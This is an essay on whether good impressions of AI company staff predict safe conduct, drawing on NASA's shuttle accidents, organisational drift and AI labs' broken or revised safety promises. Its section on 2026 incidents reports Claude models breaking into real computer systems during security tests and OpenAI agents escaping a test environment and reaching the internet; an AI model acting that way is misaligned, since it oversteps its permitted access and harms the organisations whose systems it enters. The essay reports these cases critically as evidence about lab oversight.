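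A visitor to the shuttle programme in 1985 would have met people who cancelled launches when they saw a clear danger. Vaughan reports that the religious ones prayed before every flight and that everyone's stomach tightened as the countdown ended. The visitor would have been right to think them conscientious. But they would have felt the same dread if the shuttle's seals had been sound, so the visitor could not have learned from meeting them whether the seals were safe.

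The visitor would have learned far more from a technical conversation with one of the few engineers working on the booster joint. That July, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers in writing that the joint could fail and kill the crew. His colleague Bob Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it fixed the problem. He told others on the seal team, but when the Commission asked whether he had voiced his concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

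### The pattern returned with *Columbia*

NASA lost a second shuttle after replacing the managers responsible for the *Challenger* accident, which suggests that having the wrong people was not the cause. Vaughan recounts in *System Effects* that those managers were transferred or retired early. NASA also brought astronauts into management, set up a new safety office and let engineers take part in the whole series of reviews before a launch. On 1 February 2003, after 87 more missions, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth, and another seven people died.

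During Columbia's final launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and struck the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had usable images. The design did not allow for this, but NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. When a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers gave it a lower priority than earlier foam losses. The Board compared NASA's sense of normal to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit each larger deviation.

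While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite images of the damage. Managers refused, partly because the request had not gone through the proper channels. The engineers had to show a "mandatory need" for the images, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage. The Board concluded that in both accidents managers asked engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal rule was to prove that it was safe.

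The Board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker support for her theory than it seems. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. But the facts about the foam and the refused images do not depend on her interpretation, and Ride, who served on both investigations, also noticed the resemblance.

The second accident also complicates the case for relying on structure. NASA had carried out many of the reforms recommended after *Challenger*, but the new safety office never gained direct authority over safety staff across the agency. The safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check, and later budget cuts reduced their staff. An outsider who saw only the new organisation chart would have thought NASA safer than it was.

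### Drift under pressure

Vaughan studied one agency, but the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general model of organisational drift, in which an organisation's practice gradually moves away from its stated standards without anyone deciding that it should. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures an organisation's way of working as a point inside a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the organisation fails financially; past the second, staff have more work than they will accept; past the third, the work is no longer safe.

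Managers under financial pressure look for savings, which moves the organisation away from financial failure. Staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from an unmanageable workload. People are always trying small variations in how they work, and they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. Over time, this is likely to move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation. Losses show up in the accounts and tired staff complain, but people may discover the safety limit only when they cross it.

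Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew working patterns had all reduced its safety margin. Different people had made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time in their own department. Each could have given a visitor a sensible account of their own decision but could not see how it combined with the others.

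In this model, staff who care about safety have an effect. Rasmussen includes campaigns for a "safety culture" as a force that pushes organisations back from the third boundary. But the financial pressure is constant, so the opposing force has to be constant too. He does not estimate how strong either force is, and the balance could differ between companies. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation confirms that Rasmussen's assumptions lead to his conclusion, but it cannot show whether real companies meet those assumptions.

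### Ethical fading

The people in Rasmussen's model may know they are trading safety against cost, but Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) argue in *Ethical Fading* that people often stop noticing that a decision has a moral side. They deceive themselves, act in their own interest and still believe they have kept to their principles. Four things make this easier: euphemisms, a series of small steps, each much like the last, mistakes about who or what caused a harm, and the limits of people's view of themselves.

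The first two are easy to recognise at NASA, where documents referred to "acceptable erosion" and each decision to fly differed little from the one before. But Vaughan's explanation does not depend on self-deception. The engineers she describes openly discussed the danger but misread ambiguous evidence, whereas someone whose ethics have faded no longer thinks about the danger in moral terms. A visitor might notice that an engineer never mentions the people who could be harmed, but would see nothing wrong with one who worries about them and has misjudged the evidence.

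*Stumbling Into Bad Behavior* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011) describes an experiment in which participants could break an agreement. The researchers told some that they would face a modest fine for doing so, and others that there was no penalty. Those who faced the fine cheated more. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel explain that the fine made people see the choice as financial rather than ethical. If so, a weak penalty for breaking a safety rule can be worse than none, so the mere existence of a penalty is poor evidence that a company will follow the rule.

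Tenbrunsel has also argued, as Notre Dame News reported, that people expect to behave more ethically than they do and later remember having behaved well. This is a further reason to doubt a lab researcher's promise to resign rather than help release a dangerous model, even if the researcher means it.

### Who joins an AI company

NASA's engineers had at least joined an agency that everyone wanted to succeed safely. At AI companies, people disagree about the danger, and this affects who takes the job. In the LessWrong post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Vojta Kovarik observes that a company that cared only about money would regard the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy. It would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world to avoid a certain loss of 20% of its market share, though nearly all its employees might prefer to lose the market share. Kovarik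 asks how the company could still take the gamble, and suggests several mechanisms, none of which requires anyone to plan that outcome.

One is selective hiring. Suppose that the true risk from a company's work is 10%. Nobody knows this, and applicants' estimates are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1% to 19%. On average they are exactly right. But only people whose estimate is 5% or below are willing to join, so the staff consist of equal numbers of people who think the risk is 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Their average estimate is

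(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3%

Every one of them is sincere. A visitor who meets ten of them, or a thousand, will hear that the risk is about 3%.

Now suppose that the true risk is 6% and that applicants' estimates are spread evenly from 1% to 11%. As before, the people willing to join think the risk is between 1% and 5%, with an average estimate of 3%. Because the staff's views are the same in both cases, they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence of which case is real. Meeting more staff cannot help, since they were all selected in the same way.

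The missing information is in the risk estimates of the people who refused to join. If the true risk is 10%, 14 of every 19 applicants refuse, and their estimates average 12.5%. If it is 6%, 6 of every 11 refuse, and their estimates average 8.5%. A visitor could recover the true figure by interviewing staff and people who refused in the right proportions. But people who turned a job down are hard to find, and those who speak publicly may be the most alarmed.

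The example is deliberately extreme. If applicants' estimates followed a bell curve, a higher true risk would leave more of the staff just below the 5% limit, so their views would be weak evidence of the risk. Staff may also learn about the risk at work and change their minds. But those who become more worried may leave, in which case the filtering continues after hiring.

An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied to Kovarik that selective hiring was "very real". Leogao said that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and many of those who join and care a lot become stressed and leave. According to leogao, the vast majority of OpenAI's staff do not take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. This is one person's guess, but leogao had worked there for several years and had little to gain by saying it.

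Frontier labs may filter for different beliefs. Hubinger thought that most of Anthropic's engineers were alert to the risk of extinction, and Carlsmith joined the company while estimating a double-digit chance of catastrophe, so the job does not attract only people who think the risk is low. But people who accept that AI is dangerous usually need another reason to help build it, often that their company will handle it better than its rivals would. Another commenter on the post argued that this reasoning may be correct for a particular company, but found it worrying that people at so many companies believe it about their own. They cannot all be right. People who doubt the claim about a company are unlikely to join it, so the staff's confidence in their employer is filtered in the same way as their estimates of risk.

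### Dissent and divided knowledge

Another mechanism Kovarik describes is dismissing dissenters. Suppose a release needs 20 engineers, all of whom oppose it, and the company can replace up to five who refuse to work on it. An engineer who refuses alone loses their job and delays the release by a few weeks. If six refuse together, the release stops. Each might refuse if they were sure that five others would, but none is sure, so all 20 keep working. A visitor who interviewed them would find that every one opposes the release, but it would still go ahead.

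Kovarik adds that even one person's refusal has some effect, because the company must spend time replacing them, and the replacement will probably be less skilled. The engineers could also solve their problem by agreeing in advance to act together. A visitor who wants to know whether staff could stop a release should therefore ask whether they have such an agreement, as well as how they feel about the release.

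Leogao did not think that OpenAI often fired people for worrying about extinction, and knew of only one arguable and complicated case. Most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. One reader objected that a company can filter out people with strong views on safety just as effectively by making them want to leave. Leogao's description of how people advance partly supports this objection. OpenAI gives promotions and resources for work that is obviously useful to it, and safety research gets far more support if it also improves the models or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product.

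Kovarik also suggests a company might divide up information. If recognising a danger requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk know one fact each, nobody recognises the danger. Theranos did something similar on purpose when it used code names to hide other companies' machines from its own staff. Leogao thought deliberate compartmentalisation was probably not an important reason for OpenAI's conduct, at least so far, and that it made few people more or less worried. But leogao said teams in a large company stop talking to each other by default, and getting them to talk takes constant effort.

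NASA had the second problem, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring damage and the foam, but senior managers relied on the project engineers to tell them how serious these problems were. Each level shortened the reports it passed up. In early 1985, an 18-page analysis of the O-rings was cut to a single page that left out the effect of cold. This could happen without anyone lying. A visitor who met NASA's senior managers would have heard a sincere account based on that page.

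Kovarik presents these mechanisms as possibilities and does not claim to know how strong they are, or even whether their overall effect is harmful. Their existence shows that a company of decent people *can* act recklessly. Estimating how often this happens would require looking at how companies behave.

### Organisations with very good safety records

Some research seems to support trusting organisations whose staff have the right attitudes. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. Staff there treated small errors as signs of larger problems, and in an emergency they deferred to whoever knew most about it, regardless of rank.

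In a well-known story from this research, a sailor reported losing a tool on a carrier's flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool, and they commended the sailor the next day. The outcome depended on the sailor's honesty, but also on officers who were willing to disrupt an expensive operation because of a report from someone junior.

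NASA's engineers also worried about failure, looked for damage after every flight and reported much of what they found, but they had less influence over the result. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised managers for failing to defer to the engineers who understood the problem, and recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Comparing the sailor with Boisjoly suggests that good attitudes improve an organisation's safety much more when people can act on them.

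The research on high reliability also has a selection effect. The Berkeley group chose organisations with excellent records, so it could not tell how many others had the same culture and suffered accidents anyway. The political scientist Scott Sagan later examined the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which looked like another success because there had been no accidental nuclear explosion. He found a series of near-accidents, and incentives for the people involved to play them down.

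Frontier labs also lack some of the conditions that help keep aircraft carriers safe. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and soon finds out when a procedure does not work. A lab trains a much more capable model only occasionally. A flaw in its safety tests might have no visible effect until the model is capable enough to cause serious harm, so even staff who are eager to learn from mistakes might not discover it before then.

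### The problem of hindsight

Theories of drift have the same weakness as lessons drawn from Theranos and FTX, because people develop them by starting with a disaster and looking backwards. Almost every organisation makes small compromises, and an investigator can always arrange some of them into a path to the accident. Vaughan recognised this difficulty and pointed out that after *Columbia* people forgot the mistakes that NASA's earlier reforms had prevented. The Board rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette for a related reason. NASA's staff believed that each flight was safe, whereas a player knows that the next shot may kill.

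The Board is right about what most of the staff believed, but the risk did not depend on their beliefs. The test results, the pattern of damage in cold weather and Boisjoly's memo all existed before *Challenger* flew. Someone could have calculated the 0.3% figure the night before the launch.

NASA's record also shows, without relying on hindsight, that the same managers, with the same concern for safety, were cautious when a danger was clear and took risks when it was ambiguous. When they found a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, or faulty wiring, they stopped flying, sometimes for months, until engineers had fixed it, but they accepted O-ring and foam damage because neither had an obvious link to losing a shuttle. Many warning signs in AI models are ambiguous too, since a model that misbehaves in a test may have a dangerous tendency or may merely be reacting to an artificial situation.

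The best protection against hindsight bias is to record a standard before anyone knows the outcome. In 1981 any erosion of an O-ring was outside the design, and an outsider who had written that down could have seen the limit loosen over the next four years without knowing that an accident was coming. Outsiders can do the same with frontier labs, which have already published many of their own standards.

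## What AI companies promised and what they did

Outsiders can use a lab's promises to test their impressions of its staff. The lab puts its promises in writing while visitors are forming those impressions, and a few years later anyone can compare the promises with what the lab did. If good impressions predict conduct, labs whose staff seemed sincere and careful should mostly have kept their promises, or changed them for reasons the staff would have accepted at the start.

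### Computing power and scorecards at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It announced that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models.

According to a critic who tracked OpenAI's commitments, the team never received the promised share, or even a plan for when it would. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. When US senators asked about the pledge that summer, the company replied that the pledge "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company".

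The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, because it said that many teams would contribute. But it gave the purpose as aligning superintelligence, whereas "safety efforts" could include stopping a chatbot from giving rude answers. The pledge covered a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the compute the company would ever have. If OpenAI's compute later grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total. The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the literal promise.

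Someone who met Sutskever and Leike in 2023 might have correctly judged that both wanted to spend the compute on preventing a catastrophe. That judgment would not have helped predict what happened, because they needed other people at the company to give them the compute.

OpenAI made another promise that was easier to check. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks, committed it to keeping a public scorecard with each model's risk level in every category it tracked. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that the model scored no higher than "medium" in any category. Critics complained, and OpenAI published the scores by category that August. It had also said publicly, twice, that it would hold back any model that crossed the "medium" threshold, although the framework set the limit at "high". This made the policy look stricter than it was, but the critic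 who spotted the mistake doubted that it was a lie, since OpenAI had little to gain and anyone could catch it by reading the framework.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied each level of model capability to a set of safety measures, and the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version with no commitment to slow down or stop on its own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, later defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

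There is a good argument for the change. If one company pauses and its rivals do not, the less careful companies may take the lead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" automated AI research, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow it. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. Either its leaders underestimated how much the promise could disadvantage the company, or they did not expect to have to keep it.

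In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei offered a replacement of sorts, writing that he thinks it possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The old policy called for a pause if specific safety measures were not in place, which outsiders could at least partly check, whereas the trigger is now a change in what Anthropic's leaders believe. People could rely on the old promise without knowing Amodei, but relying on the new one requires trusting his judgment, so impressions of him now matter more.

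Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argued that Anthropic's policies had always focused on distant catastrophes and neglected harm from existing models. She said in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

Many early supporters also believed that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It seems never to have made a formal commitment. Critics say that its leaders encouraged the belief in conversation, and that some employees understood them the same way. Others suspect that people who wanted to trust Anthropic heard what they hoped to hear. Both could be true, and either would be a reason to be wary of personal impressions, because people can leave a friendly conversation mistakenly believing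 they were promised something.

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to the late summer of 2026 and led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable. Zarkesh is still confident that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world", but thinks this belief helped advance the strategy. People who think their company will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify each compromise that does so.

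Vaughan found a similar gradual shift at NASA, but it happened because people misread technical evidence. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic's limits loosened because its staff thought well of the company. Zarkesh left because of these doubts and wrote the account after three months of talking mostly to people outside Anthropic, so it may present the steps as tidier than they felt at the time.

### Military work

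Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI, but gradually changed course between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence partnerships. Google's 2018 AI principles, for example, listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies ought to lead.

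Military work does not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely, and a person can reasonably come to think that democracies need AI for their defence. The episode is useful here because the four companies have very different leaders and reputations. Visitors rarely describe Meta's staff the way they describe Anthropic's, but both companies dropped the same kind of ban within about two years. A common pressure explains this better than the character of the people at any one company.

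### Attempts to score the companies

Stories about individual promises are a biased sample because critics seldom write about promises that companies kept. It is fairer to choose a list of promises first and then score every company on all of them. Jennifer Wang and colleagues did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) for eight commitments that leading AI companies made in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

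The method favours companies that publish a lot. A company that protected its model weights well but kept the details secret would score badly, even though secrecy about security can be sensible. The White House list also did not include OpenAI's compute pledge or Anthropic's promise to pause, so a company could score well on it and still drop the promise that mattered most to people who trusted it.

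The Future of Life Institute's index covers more recent conduct but does not measure whether companies kept their promises. Its reviewers grade companies on policies, governance, risk management, disclosure and other practices. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that in summer 2026 they gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C. Both got a D+ for existential safety. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous index to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

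These grades are some evidence that impressions help to rank companies, because the lab whose staff are best known for worrying about AI came first. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the grades cover only a handful of companies and the order could easily be luck. The reviewers also know the companies' reputations, and someone who already thinks Anthropic is careful may read its policies more generously.

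Testing whether good impressions predict good conduct would require data on many companies, including some whose staff did not impress visitors, with the impressions recorded before the conduct occurred. Nobody has collected such data. The best company's C+ also leaves open whether it is safe enough, and a D+ on the risk that worries people most suggests that the reviewers thought it was not.

### Changed minds or deceit

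In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, published a long case against Anthropic on LessWrong. Samin argued that its leaders had misled people, kept shifting their positions towards OpenAI's, and lobbied to weaken regulation, and that its governance was weak and open to influence from investors. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of another charge, that Anthropic had put hidden clauses in severance agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it, and gave them up only after the public had condemned OpenAI for something similar. Samin called a co-founder's later statement about those agreements "a straightforward lie", citing former employees.

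Samin's post described a strong internal culture of wanting to do good, and did not accuse the ordinary staff of bad faith. It concluded that a company that needs to keep such people has a reason to *appear* to share their values, whether or not its leaders will act on them when it matters.

One commenter objected that the post was written to lower trust in Anthropic when it should have tried to understand the company. They argued that leaders sometimes need to change their minds, so acting differently from what they once said may show that they have learned something. The commenter wanted critics to state a standard first, then compare Anthropic with that standard, other AI labs or companies in general. They also thought outsiders underestimate how many things lab leaders have to manage at once, and how easily a broadly trustworthy person could get a few of them wrong. The commenter was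 a friend of people Samin had criticised before, and disclosed that about two-thirds of their wealth was in OpenAI shares.

Another reader replied that motives did not matter. This reader argued that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then gone against them, and that this was all anyone needed to know when deciding whether to rely on its next commitment. The reader thought that any decision to work with strangers is doomed if it depends on guessing their psychology.

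A small calculation with invented figures supports much of this reply. Suppose that in 2023 an outsider thought it equally likely that Anthropic's leaders never meant to keep the promise to pause (bad faith), that they meant it but would give way little by little under pressure (drift), or that they meant it and would change it only for good reasons (reasonable revision). Suppose also that the chance of their dropping the promise within three years is 80% under bad faith, 60% under drift and 30% under reasonable revision. Once they have dropped it, the probability of bad faith is

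0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 47%

and the probabilities of drift and reasonable revision are about 35% and 18%. The likelihood ratio between bad faith and drift is only 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, so the event hardly helps to tell a liar from someone who gave way. But the probability that the leaders will abandon promises under pressure, for either reason, has risen from 67% to 82%. An outsider can therefore learn something about the next promise without settling whether anyone lied about the last one.

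The objection about changed minds still matters because the argument depends on the 30% figure. If even excellent leaders would almost certainly have dropped the promise once they saw how fast AI was advancing, its removal is hardly evidence of anything. The best way to estimate the figure is to ask what would have counted as a good reason for dropping the promise in 2023, before anyone knew what would happen. Competition from less careful companies was already an obvious possibility then, so it is unlikely to be something leaders learned later.

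A third commenter thought it was a mistake to talk about trusting Anthropic at all, because its executives, staff, directors and investors each influence different decisions. This person was fairly sympathetic to the company and thought it had probably been right to push capabilities forward, but believed that its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour when they discussed whether they would do so. They also thought that most Anthropic staff trust the leadership too much, and that few have time to check its decisions on matters such as state legislation. Someone else replied that one can trust or distrust a company to do what it says, even if everyone in charge is trustworthy, because trustworthiness can be lost when people combine their decisions.

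### The MisAnthropic Statement and the replies to it

The dispute became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. A group organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

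The signatories disagree about almost everything else in AI. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they include safety researchers as well as Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl also signed. Such a broad group is less likely to share one bias. But people who sign the same text have not each investigated separately, much like the investors who followed one another into Theranos. Many of the signatories are experts in mathematics, law or philosophy, and a few run their own AI companies.

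The charges vary in strength. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", because it published the new policy and the press covered it. The complaint about racing is strong because it rests on the company's own words. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety sees a disconnect between such warnings and the attempt to build self-improving AI, which it says the company has presented to investors as a core advantage.

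The evidence on lobbying is mixed. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden parts of state law, and safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had published months earlier into bill text and left out some of what it eventually wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was not reassured, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company shows what it would accept when it circulates a bill. But Anthropic had also backed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the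 one that passed.

The statement does not rank Anthropic below its competitors, so someone who likes its staff could accept every charge and still prefer Anthropic.

Nate Soares, who signed the statement and had learned from misjudging Bankman-Fried to separate good aims from good conduct, made a different argument the next day. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he compared the company's behaviour with its leaders' beliefs, which avoids arguing over what they promised. They say superintelligence might destroy humanity, that they cannot stop others from building it, and that they can build it more safely. Soares did not claim to know whether these beliefs justify taking part in building it, but he argued that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary. Instead, when the broadcaster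 Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei talked about a researcher who had resigned, and said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

How damaging this is depends on how large Amodei really thinks the risk is. He wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks very small, and someone who believes that has less reason to sound desperate. He had also done some of what Soares asks for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he announced in September that the industry had to slow its improvement of models, and two months later he proposed laws to that end. Soares could answer that a leader who was really trying to change the circumstances would not dodge the question on television.

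Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, and remains true to its vision. Amodei had given a fuller defence in October, when he replied to nine criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin had criticised, among other things, the new scaling policy, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called some of the nine ordinary business, defended others and admitted that three "could have been handled better". Before addressing them, he listed things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year that had cost it money. He said it had filtered biological questions very aggressively, delayed a powerful model called Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China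 and clashed with the US Department of War.

These are costly signals, meaning acts that require a sacrifice someone without the relevant quality would be unlikely to make, so they are better evidence than an interview. But Amodei chose his list, just as Calvin chose his, and the two lists cannot simply cancel out. Amodei conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each act. Mowshowitz rejected the idea of nefarious schemes but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, some of them hidden from the public. An act is not evidence of care if a careless company would have had to do the same.

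### Incidents and pauses in 2026

A visitor who finds the staff candid would expect them to admit mistakes, so the companies' handling of their own accidents is a further test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real.

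The assessment Anthropic published was unflattering. But Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the configuration error best explained the incidents, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from the letter. Criticism of the letter was one of the three criticisms Amodei accepted. Someone who found Anthropic's staff candid would have expected the assessment but not the letter. A visitor's impression may depend on which staff they meet, since the researchers who study a model's behaviour are not necessarily the people who write to Congress about it.

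In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which set out plans to secure its research environments and monitor its models' reasoning more widely. About a month later, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

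OpenAI described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

Both companies deserve some credit for these disclosures, but less than if they could have kept the incidents secret. When a model breaks into another organisation's systems, that organisation may find out and disclose it first. OpenAI's pause is better evidence than its August plans, because stopping its best models for 11 days was expensive, while announcing the plans was easy. The September breach reflects badly on OpenAI's competence, and someone impressed by its staff's sincerity in August would not have foreseen it.

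On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No accident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there added that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

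The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the progress that would have gone into the AI model still happens.

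Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this to achieve more. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants governments to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

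Slowing AI by two or three days achieves little, but slowing AI was only part of the aim. Six weeks of security work could prevent theft of the model's weights even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. What the delay shows about Anthropic's leaders depends on what they expected to lose by it, not on what it achieved. By Amodei's account, they gave up a good part of a lead, nine months after they had removed the promise that might have required them to do so.

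The delay is also the closest thing yet to a test of Hubinger's 2023 guess that Anthropic's engineers would be happy to stop if the leadership told them to. But the leaders stopped only one training run, for six weeks, while smaller research continued. Hubinger's critic had proposed a survey about going two years without building any large language models.

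## What governance, audits and incentives show, and how they fail

Anthropic's leaders chose to delay their next model, but nobody could have made them delay it unless the company's structure gave someone that power. Structural evidence can seem more solid than an impression because outsiders can read a company's bylaws or an auditor's report. Its weight, like that of an impression, depends on how often an unsafe company would have the same bylaws or get the same report.

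### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff

In 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a business that could take investors' money. OpenAI announced that investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, partly so that it could attract staff with "startup-like equity". TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that the nonprofit kept control of the business through a second company, which it wholly owned.

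By November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: founders Sam Altman (the chief executive), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who did not work there. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article written that month, a majority of directors could add or remove members, and the board decided whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. The board's duty was to humanity, and it answered only to itself. Microsoft owned 49% of the business but had no seat. McCauley later testified that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

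On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI's managers learned of it from the public announcement, according to the newsletter *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Brockman resigned that day, along with three senior researchers and dozens of other staff. Over the weekend the board negotiated with Altman, then appointed a different chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to create a project for Altman, Brockman and anyone who left with them. He later testified that he wanted to prevent OpenAI from collapsing, according to California Insider. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported at the time that more than 95% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave by Monday afternoon. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too.

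Altman returned within days. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, stayed on the new board. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes a description of Nadella as "instrumental" in bringing Altman back and choosing that board.

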